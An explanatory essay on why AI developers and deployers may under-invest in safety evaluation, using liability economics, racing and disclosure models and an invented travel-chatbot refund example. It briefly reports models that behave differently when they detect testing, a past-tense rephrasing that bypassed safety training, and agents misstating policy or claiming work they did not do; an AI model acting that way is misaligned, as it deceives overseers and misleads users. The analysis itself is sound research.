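# Under-investment in AI safety evaluation and the division of responsibility between developers and users

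## Who tests an AI system, and who can be harmed by what the tests miss?

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model, or a product built on one, to find out what harm it could cause and how often. The companies that build and sell AI systems largely decide for themselves how much of this testing to do before release, and much of the harm their tests miss falls on others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a typical market failure, because a company's development costs don't include all the harm its product does to society, so the company may have too little reason to spend money on reducing that harm. The report adds that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility for what an AI system does, and that it is unclear how well existing liability law deals with this shared responsibility.

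Arguments about the subject often treat three questions as one, though each may have a different answer: who can prevent a harm, who pays for it, and who must explain it.

### From a model to a lost holiday

In an invented example, a company (the developer) trains a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and sells access to it over the internet. A travel agency (the deployer) buys access, adds its own instructions, booking records and cancellation rules, and puts the result on its website as a chatbot. A traveller (the user) who has booked a £900 trip asks the chatbot whether she can still cancel. The chatbot replies that she can get a full refund up to 48 hours before departure, but the agency gives no refunds in the last fourteen days. She cancels ten days ahead and gets no refund. Half of the £900 belonged to a friend (a third party), who had paid her in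 cash and never dealt with either company.

The developer could have tested the model's general behaviour, such as how often it contradicts a document it has been given or how reliably it follows a business's instructions. But the developer could not have tested the chatbot against the agency's refund rule, which it had never seen. It may not learn much after the sale either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government study, reports, citing earlier research, that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes the information on.

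Unlike the developer, the agency has the rules, the past bookings and the questions that travellers ask. It can therefore put a few hundred of those questions to the chatbot before launch and compare each answer with the right one. But it usually can't retrain the model or see how the developer trained it.

The traveller's friend can't test anything, and the traveller can check only one answer. If she looked up the agency's terms to check it, she would hardly need the chatbot, and she would learn almost nothing from one correct answer about how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong.

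*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes a similar division of labour. Those who build applications are best placed to test what happens when people use them, including whether they work equally well for different groups. Governments should assess effects on society at large, which can take years to appear. The division is flexible, since one company may be both developer and deployer, and outside specialists may be good judges of an application in a high-stakes field such as medicine.

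### The main kinds of evaluation

A capability test gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results to find out what the model can do, including things nobody wants it to do. A standardised set of tasks that many developers use is called a benchmark. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures, changing their approach as they go. In a field trial, people use the system in a realistic setting. Monitoring covers any measurement after release, from reading conversation logs to collecting incident reports.

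These methods can give quite different pictures of the same product. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, ran a pilot that included a travel-planning chatbot. Its fixed prompts asked, for example, how to get from Gaithersburg to Baltimore's Inner Harbor by public transport, and how the answer changes for a friend in a wheelchair. Red-teamers were told to make the chatbot state false travel information with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned trips to suit their own preferences. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, one travel application scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red-teaming and 2.36 in the field trial. An agency that ran only the fixed prompts would have been reassured. But a meal-planning application in the same pilot showed the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming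 and 2.80 in the field trial. The pilot was small (the travel task had five fixed prompts), so the exact numbers don't deserve much weight, but the differences make it hard to argue that one method can replace the others.

Monitoring has a separate justification. Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, note that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use. Workshop participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked how to reduce the burden on the end user.

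### What a deployer's test can and cannot find

Tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, already comes close to the agency's test. One AI system plays a customer and another plays a service agent with a database and a written policy to follow. The airline tasks include cancellations and refund rules. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), such tasks naturally bring out failures like incorrect information and policy violations.

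A benchmark score can miss those failures because it usually measures only whether the agent reached the right outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), by researchers at the travel-technology firm Amadeus, examines how three models from 2025 reached their outcomes on airline and retail tasks. It checks whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether it reported data correctly, along with some measures of how well it served the customer. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation. An AI model did most of the judging, though the researchers also reviewed 131 cases by hand. For the travel agency, this is the most important finding, because the traveller lost her money over a statement, and a chatbot can misstate the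 refund rule while processing a cancellation perfectly.

Newer models reach the right outcome more often. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, built a corrected Japanese version of the benchmark, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 84.7%. The simulated customer or the test itself can also cause a run to fail, so the remainder is not the rate at which agents fail. Another model, GLM-5.2, failed 16 of 150 airline runs, and an AI judge attributed only 7 of those failures to the agent and the rest to the customer or the test. That suggests an agent failure rate for GLM-5.2 nearer 5% than 11%, at least by the outcome measure.

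The tests also have faults. Yano and colleagues found that about a tenth of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, because nobody could solve them or the "right" answer depended partly on chance. The original scoring also excluded runs in which a model kept returning an empty response. Counting those runs as failures lowered one small model's airline score from 93.3 to 28.7. A deployer who chose that model for its published score would have bought a system that failed about seven times in ten on the airline tasks.

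### Why testing is not safety, and why some harm remains

Even an excellent test only produces information. Suppose the agency learns that its chatbot misstates the refund rule in one answer out of a hundred. The next traveller is just as likely to be misled until someone rewrites the instructions, sends cancellation questions to a clerk or takes the chatbot down. Those steps also cost money. Safety investment means all spending that lowers expected harm, and evaluation is the part that shows where to spend the rest.

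Residual harm is the harm that still occurs after the parties have done their testing and put safeguards in place. Some of it comes from faults that nobody found. Users can phrase a request in endless ways, and Bengio and colleagues describe research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. In another study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

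Sampling error can also hide failures. If the agency asks 500 cancellation questions and every answer is right, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), even if the test questions perfectly resemble the real ones. At that rate, 20,000 such questions a year would produce 120 wrong answers. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, where a failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low.

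The rest of the residual harm comes from faults that somebody found but chose not to fix, because the repair would have cost more than it was worth. That decision can be reasonable, but it looks worse when someone else loses the £900.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things here. Much of what follows comes from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

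Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility. A party has it if its action or product was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. The developer qualifies through its model, the agency through its decision to launch, and the traveller through the decision to cancel. Identifying these causes helps in working out what to fix, but settles very little about who is to blame.

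A party is morally responsible only if it caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the result. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or of an ordinary standard of care. If the agency's staff had seen the refund error in a trial and launched the chatbot anyway, they would meet all of these conditions, but the traveller, who had no reason to doubt the answer, would not. Porter and colleagues exclude the chatbot because it cannot choose to act differently.

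Legal liability here means a duty to pay for harm, as distinct from criminal liability, which leads to punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone without a contract usually sues for negligence. The claimant must show that the other party owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. A contract also creates duties, but with few exceptions only between those who signed it. The traveller may therefore have a contract claim against the agency but none against the developer, and her friend has no contract with either. The agency's contract with the developer may determine which company ultimately bears the loss.

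A party can also be liable without being at fault. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that one can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. This conflicts slightly with Porter and colleagues, who list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two views can probably be reconciled, because someone the payer answers for did cause the harm.

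The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the political scientist Mark Bovens was writing about the European Union. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. *LAAF* (2026) adapts this to applications built on language models and lists five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explanation, and implications for the actor. If any is missing, there is no accountability. An agency is accountable, for example, if it must answer a complaint before an ombudsman with power to fine it. Publishing a safety document, however detailed, does not make a developer accountable if nobody can question the document. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who suffered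 the harm deserve a place in the forum, which here would include the friend.

Paying compensation is therefore separate from explaining what went wrong. The agency might refund the £900 on condition that nobody asks how the error happened, or give a full account of careful testing and owe nothing. Blame can also be misplaced. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. At the travel agency, the person blamed might be a clerk whose job is to skim thousands of chat logs.

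### What "too little testing" means

A party under-invests in evaluation when another unit of testing would prevent more expected harm than it costs. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, added up over everyone who might suffer it. Since a test prevents harm only through the repair that follows, the condition for under-investment can be written as

$$p \times (H - r) > c$$

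where *p* is the chance that the next round of testing exposes a fault, *H* is the harm that repairing the fault would prevent, *r* is the cost of the repair and *c* is the cost of the round.

In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that the agency's chatbot misstates the refund rule in one answer out of a hundred. If it does, 20,000 questions a year would produce 200 wrong answers, and if a quarter of those travellers act on them and lose £600 each, the year's harm is £30,000. A round of 500 test questions would almost certainly reveal the fault. The round costs £5,000, and fixing the fault would cost £4,000. Before the cost of the round, the expected gain is 0.3 × (£30,000 − £4,000), or £7,800. That is more than £5,000, so an agency that skips the round is testing too little, even though there is a 70% chance that the round would find nothing. This calculation counts the full £30,000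 whoever loses it, but an agency that expects to refund only part of it has less reason to pay for the test.

Now suppose the round finds no fault. The chance that a fault of this size is still there drops to about 0.3%, and a second identical round would be worth roughly £70. The agency should stop, having spent £5,000 in all. A developer whose model serves thousands of businesses might spend millions and still spend too little, because one more test could prevent the same error in all of their products. So neither a small testing budget nor a harm that the tests missed is by itself proof of under-investment. Proving it would require an estimate of what the next test would have found, which is hard to get because that test was never run.

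## Why might a developer test less than society would want?

Economists built their standard model of accidents for drivers, factories and explosives, long before anyone applied it to AI. The version in Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) has three quantities. Someone spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as spending rises, and an accident would do harm *h*. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

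$$x + p(x)h$$

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cost 100. With no care, its probability is 15%, so the expected total cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. High care would prevent more accidents, but moderate care is best because the extra 3 spent on high care reduces expected harm by only 2.

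How much care people take depends on what they have to pay. Someone who never pays for accidents takes no care. Under strict liability, a person who causes an accident pays for it however careful they were, so their costs are the same as society's and they choose moderate care. Under negligence, they pay for the accident only if they took less care than the courts require. If the courts require moderate care, a person can spend 3 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing on care and expect to pay 15 for accidents, so they again choose moderate care.

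### A developer's testing budget

Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer can buy testing at $1m a unit, a price that includes repairing whatever the tests find. An accident would cost $500m. Its probability is 20% with no testing and 0.2 × exp(−*t*/5) after *t* units, so it halves about every three and a half units. In millions of dollars, the total cost to society is

$$t + 100e^{-t/5}$$

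At the start, testing prevents expected harm at a rate of $20m a unit. This rate falls as testing continues, and society should stop testing when the rate reaches $1m, the price of a unit. That happens at *t* = 5 ln 20, or about 15 units, when the chance of an accident is 1% and the expected harm is $5m. A sixteenth unit would cost $1m and prevent only about $0.9m of expected harm.

A developer makes the same calculation with its own costs and losses. If it bears a share *s* of the loss, and each unit of testing costs it *c* million dollars, it stops testing when the expected harm to everyone falls to 5*c*/*s* million dollars. A lower share or a higher testing cost therefore leaves more expected harm.

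| The developer | Units of testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm left | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bears the whole loss | 15.0 | 1% | $5m | $20m |
| bears 10% of the loss | 3.5 | 10% | $50m | $53m |
| can pay at most $100m | 6.9 | 5% | $25m | $32m |
| bears the whole loss, but forfeits $3m of business to rivals with each unit of delay | 8.0 | 4% | $20m | $28m |

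The last column leaves out the forfeited business, because the rivals gain what the developer loses.

### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The developer that bears 10% of the loss stops at 3.5 units of testing because the next unit costs $1m and would save it only $0.9m, even though that unit would prevent about $9m of harm in total.

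A developer's share can be this low even where the law entitles every victim to full compensation. Some victims never learn that an AI system harmed them, and others can't afford to prove it. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If a lawsuit costs more than the harm, nobody sues, and the person who could have prevented the harm has no reason to do so, even if prevention would have cost a hundredth as much. A traveller who loses £900 to a chatbot's mistake could easily have to spend more than that to sue.

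For other harms, it is not obvious who would sue or who would be sued. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, mentions reduced trust in online sources, which is too diffuse to attribute to one company. It also points out that biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants, not the courts that buy it.

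### Losses too large to pay

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The developer with $100m treats a $500m accident as a $100m accident, because it can't lose more than it has. It stops testing at 6.9 units, and doubling the damages awarded to victims would not change its decision. It would still have good reason to prevent accidents that cost less than $100m, so it neglects the largest ones. Shavell adds that such companies take on too much risky activity.

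The largest AI developers could pay $500m. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, considers much larger losses, using Hurricane Katrina (about $125bn) and the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States (about $16 trillion) as reference points. A developer able to pay $100bn would bear about 0.6% of a loss as large as the pandemic's. A small travel agency, by contrast, might go bankrupt over a few hundred bad refunds.

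### Rivals that do not wait

The racing developer in the table would pay for the whole accident, yet it still stops testing at about 8 units. Each unit costs it $4m, with $1m spent on the testing and $3m in business lost to rivals while it waits. Askell and colleagues list several reasons why being early might be worth that much. Customers find it costly to switch later, and the leader gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. When one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs because they expect to fall behind.

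Suppose two identical developers both stop after 8 units of testing. If both continued to 15, neither would lose business to the other. Each would spend $7m more but avoid $15m of expected harm, so both would be better off. But either could then gain by stopping one unit sooner. It would save $1m, take $3m of business from its rival and add only about $1m to its own expected losses. Each knows this about the other, so without some way to hold both to 15, both would return to 8.

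How much of this applies to AI depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario. Delay can also harm society. If customers went without a useful product while the developer tested, and nobody else gained the $3m, 8 units would be the right amount.

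The causes can combine. A developer that bears 10% of the loss and is also in the race would pay $4m for its first unit of testing but save only $1.8m, so it does no testing. The developer with only $100m doesn't test either if it is racing, because its first unit would save it $3.6m, less than the $4m it would pay. In both cases the expected harm stays at $100m.

### Buyers who cannot see the tests

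None of this would matter much if everyone at risk were a customer who knew how risky the product was. Suppose customers bear the whole $500m loss and have no right to compensation. If they can see that a developer has done 15 units of testing, they expect $95m less harm than with no testing, and will together pay up to $95m more for the product. The tests cost $15m, so the developer gains up to $80m. Shavell concludes more generally that companies take the right amount of care without any liability when customers know the risks perfectly. But if customers can't tell 15 units of testing from none, they pay the same price either way, and the developer saves $15m by skipping the tests.

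Buyers of AI are probably closer to the second situation. Askell and colleagues write that few customers can judge a complex AI model, just as passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software. Buyers could wait to see how often a model fails, but by then somebody has been hurt. Published scores don't always help. The small model that kept returning empty responses on the airline tasks had a high public score.

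Shavell observes that a negligence rule encourages only the kinds of care that a court can check. A court can find out how fast a driver was going but not how often she looked in the mirror, so drivers have less reason to look. Similarly, a court could probably count a developer's test questions but would have more trouble judging how hard they were. A developer that expects to be judged on the number of questions may therefore use easier ones.

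### Results that rivals can use for free

Some test results are useful to every developer. After the discovery of the past-tense trick, for example, other companies could check their own models for it. Whoever pays for such a discovery gets only part of its value.

Suppose ten developers each face the accident in the example, and one of them publishes test results that work equally well for all ten. Society would want about 26 units of testing, because each unit reduces ten risks. The developer that pays for the tests still stops at 15 units, even if it bears the whole cost of its own accidents. The expected harm across the ten companies is then $50m, and another $11.5m of testing would have reduced it to $5m. Worse, each developer may wait for another to test first.

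Friedman makes this argument about tools for keeping AI systems under control. One company's use of a tool doesn't prevent others from using it, and anyone can copy the tool once it is public, so it is hard to profit from. The argument is weaker for tests that are specific to one product. Nobody else gains much from knowing that a travel agency's chatbot misstates its refund rule. A developer can also keep its results secret and advertise a safer product. This restores some of its incentive to test, but rivals then have to pay for the same tests again.

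### Why a firm might prefer not to know

The reasons given so far could also lead a company to spend too little on brakes or fire doors. Testing has the added problem of creating a record. If a developer looks for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, the test report may later prove in court that the company knew. A developer can avoid having such a report to disclose by not running the test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) mentions litigation over companies' failure to disclose the risks of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

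The liability rule determines whether that makes ignorance profitable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain fault, which would cause $100m of harm. A $2m test would reveal the fault, and a $30m repair would remove it. Repairing without testing isn't worthwhile, since it would cost $30m to prevent $20m of expected harm. Testing first and repairing only if the fault is found would cost $2m plus a 20% chance of paying $30m, or $8m on average, and would prevent all of the harm, so society would want the developer to test.

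| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | With the test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20m | $8m | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | $0 | $8m | No |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | $20m | $8m | Yes |

Under the rule that judges developers only on what they actually knew, the developer that didn't test has behaved reasonably. It knew only of a 20% risk, and a $30m repair would have been excessive to prevent $20m of expected harm. It owes nothing, and the victims bear that harm. If it had tested and found the fault, it would have had to pay for either the repair or the harm.

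Shavell (1992) studied this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), who extend the analysis in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads to the right amount of information-gathering, while the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. When a company is judged by what it actually knew, it can avoid damages by taking the care that suits its knowledge, whether it is informed or not. Learning about the risk then changes only what the company spends on care and on the test itself, so ignorance is cheaper if that spending would rise on average.

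A developer gains from not testing when the repair is so expensive that nobody would expect it without proof of a fault. But if the repair in the example cost $10m instead of $30m, a reasonable developer would have to make it even without testing, because it would prevent $20m of expected harm. Testing first would bring the average cost, including any repair, down to $4m, since four times out of five the developer would find that no repair was needed. Even a rule that judged the developer on what it actually knew would then encourage the test.

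A rule based on what the developer *should* have known removes the advantage of ignorance if courts treat skipping a worthwhile test as careless, or require the repairs that the test would have shown to be necessary. Victims must also have a good enough chance of winning, and the developer must be able to pay enough of the damages. In the example, skipping the test saves the developer $8m but adds $20m in expected damages. The developer will still skip it if it thinks the chance of having to pay when harm occurs is below 40%, or if it can pay less than $40m of the $100m.

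The court also has to estimate what the missing test would have cost and what it would have found. It can do this when the danger is familiar and other developers routinely test for it. When nobody has described the danger yet, the estimate may be close to guesswork, and the first developer to look for it takes on a legal risk that rivals avoid by not looking. The rule therefore probably helps least where a new kind of test would be most informative.

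Insurance can also discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a risk-averse company may prefer to stay ignorant and insure itself at an average price, because a bad test result would raise its costs. This can happen even under strict liability, or under a rule that treats every failure to become informed as negligence. The exception in their analysis is a negligence standard that expects companies to know only what was worth finding out. Under that standard, learning never makes a company worse off. They assume, however, that courts make no mistakes. They also note that a well-designed insurance policy could remove the problem under strict liability.

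Negligence liability can also encourage companies to gather too much information about risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite an argument by Louis Kaplow and Shavell that this happens because a company that learns of a risk and takes the required care no longer has to pay for the harm that remains.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring developers to publish what they find can lead them to find less, even though it seems an obvious way to help buyers. In their analysis, each company makes a different product whose risk it doesn't know but can pay to discover. Buyers know how risky such products are in general, but they can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or none.

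Suppose a product's expected harm to each buyer is equally likely to be $10, $20 or $60, and half of the companies have tested theirs. If disclosure is voluntary, companies that find $10 or $20 announce it, and companies that find $60 keep quiet. The average harm among all the silent products, tested and untested, is $37.50, so buyers assume that figure for each one. They therefore underestimate the harm from the $60 products and overestimate the harm from the untested ones, which average $30.

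If the price falls by a dollar for each dollar of harm that buyers expect, a test is worth $15 per buyer on average. A good result raises the price by $17.50 or $27.50, and a bad one leaves it unchanged because the company can hide it. If the law requires companies to disclose test results, buyers assume that a silent company hasn't tested, and expect $30 of harm from its product. A test would then raise the price by $20 or $10, or lower it by $30. These changes cancel out on average, so the company has no reason to pay for the test.

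In the full analysis, companies also adjust their prices and sales, so testing keeps some value to them under mandatory disclosure, but always less than under voluntary disclosure. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. Either rule could be better overall, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers more of what companies know but leads companies to find out less. This result also holds under negligence, but under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers expect compensation for any harm.

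Polinsky and Shavell's analysis applies only partly to AI because it assumes that companies choose their level of care before they learn the risk, so they can't use a test result to repair the product. AI developers can, which gives them a reason to test that the analysis leaves out. Polinsky and Shavell also say that a disclosure duty would do no damage if the government could perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, they note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

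This work is theoretical. It explains why a company might choose not to test, but neither pair of economists measures how often companies make that choice.

### The case that developers already have reason enough

Someone who thinks the existing pressures are adequate could object that the example of a developer bearing 10% of the loss exaggerates the problem. Companies can be sued, have reputations to protect and sell to demanding customers. The people who run them could also be harmed by their own systems.

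Liability is the most direct of these pressures, and a negligence rule can work better than the table suggests. Because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing, the last few units of testing can remove its entire liability. If courts required 15 units in the example, a developer able to pay only about $185m would do all 15, whereas under strict liability it would stop at 10. But the developer with $100m would still stop at 6.9 units, which costs it about $12m in testing and expected damages, against $15m for meeting the standard. The racing developer would still stop at 8, because reaching 15 would cost it $60m in testing and lost business, against $52m for stopping at 8 and risking damages. A standard also has no effect on companies that expect no one to sue.

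Reputation can make up for some of this. Suppose the developer that bears 10% of the loss, or $50m, would also lose $200m in future profit if an accident became public. With $250m at stake, it would do 11.5 units of testing, and the expected harm would fall from $50m to $10m. This only works if people trace the accident to the developer and customers care. Askell and colleagues expect reputation to matter most to companies that look far ahead and deal repeatedly with the same customers and regulators, though they cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is not simple. A company also can't lose more future business than it has, which limits the effect of reputation much as liability is limited. Concern for reputation can even discourage testing if a published bad result would hurt sales before any accident.

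Business buyers are better placed than most consumers to ask for test results, run their own tests and switch to another developer. If a business customer expected to bear 60% of the accident's cost and could judge the quality of the testing, it would pay the developer to reduce that risk. The developer would then act as if it bore 70% of the loss, and would do about 13 units of testing. But the customer pays only to prevent harm that it would bear itself. A travel agency has little reason to demand better tests if the travellers it misleads rarely complain. Each company may also be able to leave the testing to the other, which needs a separate analysis.

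The argument from shared danger applies to catastrophes. If an AI system caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or worse, the developer's owners and staff would be among the victims. Suppose the loss were $16 trillion and they valued their own stake, including their lives, at $50bn. With the same testing costs and probabilities as before, they would do 38 units of testing. The argument is right that shared danger would make them test far more than in any of the earlier cases, but society would want 67 units. Stopping at 38 would leave $1.6bn of expected harm, compared with $5m at 67.

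The argument also assumes that the developer's own caution affects whether the harm happens. A developer that expects a less careful rival to build the same system may think that slowing down protects nobody. Friedman reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, described himself as "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they would arrive with or without him. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the winner of a race thinks its own system is worse than no system at all but better than a rival's. Shared danger also gives developers little reason to prevent ordinary harms, such as a traveller's £900 loss over a refund, because nobody at the developer bears the loss.

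Decency can also lead a developer to test more. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit. They treat that assumption as a worst case and warn that it could become self-fulfilling. In the accident model, a developer that cares about its victims acts as if it bore a larger share of the loss. If it cared about them as much as about itself, it would do all 15 units of testing, though a race would still reduce that towards 8.

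### When these pressures are enough

Askell and colleagues argue that market pressure works when both the company and its customers have accurate information about safety and customers respond to it. Where harm also reaches outsiders, liability or regulation has to make the company pay for it. A supplier that sells a narrow diagnostic tool to a few hospitals might come close to meeting these conditions if the hospitals test the tool themselves, bear the cost of its errors and can easily change supplier. The developer of a general-purpose model with millions of users is much further from meeting them.

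Where companies are racing, they also need some way to trust each other. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help them cooperate: the companies trust one another, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, a careful company loses little if a rival cheats, a company that cheats gains little, and everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful. Cooperating here means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. Shared danger may not persuade one developer to wait alone, but it gives all of them a reason to want an agreement.

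Drug companies also profit from being early to market, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, industry rules, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive enough to prevent it. The racing developer in the example shows why more than one of these may be needed. Liability for the whole loss led it to do only 8 units of testing, but if every rival also had to complete 15 units before release, it would no longer lose $3m of business for each unit it completed.

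## How does the split between model makers and deployers affect testing?

In the standard accident model, one company decides how much to test, but an AI product usually has at least two companies behind it. A travel agency that buys access to a language model may assume that the developer has already checked how often the model invents facts. The developer may assume that any sensible agency will check this before launching a chatbot. Each saves money if the other does the testing. Economists call this free-riding, and it can leave in place a fault that either company could have found cheaply.

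*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's work on accidents to warn that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to do too little. The paper gives the example of a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step and risks being held liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error faces no such risk.

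Formal models make it possible to work out when this happens, and they don't all give the same answer.

### A weak rule that makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a regulator, a developer and a deployer. The regulator moves first and may set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the final product, or for both. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how safe to make its model. Finally, the deployer either makes it safer or walks away, and if it walks away, neither company earns anything. Safety is a single number that covers everything the companies do to make the system less harmful, including testing, safety training and safeguards.

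In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Two companies that add 0.25 each therefore spend 0.125 in total, while one company that adds 0.5 alone spends 0.25. If they share the revenue equally, the developer's profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s - a^2$$

and the deployer's profit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s - (s-a)^2$$

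where *a* is the safety of the developer's model and *s* is the safety of the final product.

The deployer moves last. Each unit of safety it adds brings it half a unit of revenue, and it stops when adding more would cost more than it brings in. It therefore adds 0.25, however safe the model already was. The developer can predict this, so it knows that if it does less, the final product will be less safe by the same amount, and it also finds it worthwhile to add 0.25. The final product has a safety of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

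Now suppose the law requires a final safety of 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50, and puts the duty on the deployer alone. The developer can now do nothing and leave the deployer to meet the requirement. Raising safety from 0 to 0.49 alone costs the deployer 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it goes ahead for a profit of about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 for no work, and safety falls to 0.49.

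That is a small fall, but a weaker floor could reduce safety more. With equal shares, the developer gains by doing nothing whenever the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 can't reduce safety because it requires more than the companies were already doing.

The result also holds when the shares are unequal. In their own calculation, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate after learning that the floor is 0.49. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, the deployer only breaks even, and safety is again 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this type, every split that gives both companies a share has some floor that backfires. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger.

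This result depends on the developer having invested in safety before the rule existed, which it did in this model because safer products earned more. If buyers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the developer may have had little safety investment to cut, and even a weak minimum safety standard for the deployer could help. A weak standard therefore risks backfiring mainly in markets that already reward safety.

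### Why a promise is not enough

Both companies could earn a profit of more than 0.1875. Their combined profit is highest when the developer makes a model with a safety level of 0.5 and the deployer raises it to 1, which gives each company 0.25. But promises alone aren't enough to achieve this outcome.

Suppose the developer keeps its promise and delivers a model with a safety of 0.5. If the deployer keeps its promise too, it earns 0.25. If it adds only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5, it earns 0.3125. The developer would then earn 0.125, which is less than it would earn without an agreement. The developer can anticipate this, so it invests only 0.25.

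Legal minimums of 0.5 for the model and 1 for the final product solve this problem because they prevent either company from breaking the deal.

| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Final product at least 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
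| Final product at least 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Model at least 0.5, final product at least 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strong floor on the final product alone achieves the same safety as floors on both the model and the product, but the developer does just enough work to keep the deployer in the deal. A floor on the model alone raises safety but leaves the developer worse off. Only the two floors together leave both companies better off than with no rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

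If a regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce these floors, the companies could perhaps write the same numbers into a contract and sue over a breach. The argument for regulation is therefore strongest when an inspector can see things that the companies can't prove to each other or to a court. The model also counts harm to outsiders only through its effect on revenue. A safety level of 1 is best for the two companies, but a higher level might be better for society.

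### One developer and many competing deployers

A developer usually sells to many competing deployers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) gives the example of several travel agencies that use the same language model as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, but the developer loses nothing directly.

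The developer moves first and decides how much safety work to do on the model. Each agency then bargains separately with the developer over a fee, adds its own safety work, and competes with the other agencies for customers. Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy models safety investment as a whole. In Tsoy's model, this investment consists of examples that the companies collect for safety training. The developer's examples help every agency, but an agency's own examples help it more because they are closer to its business.

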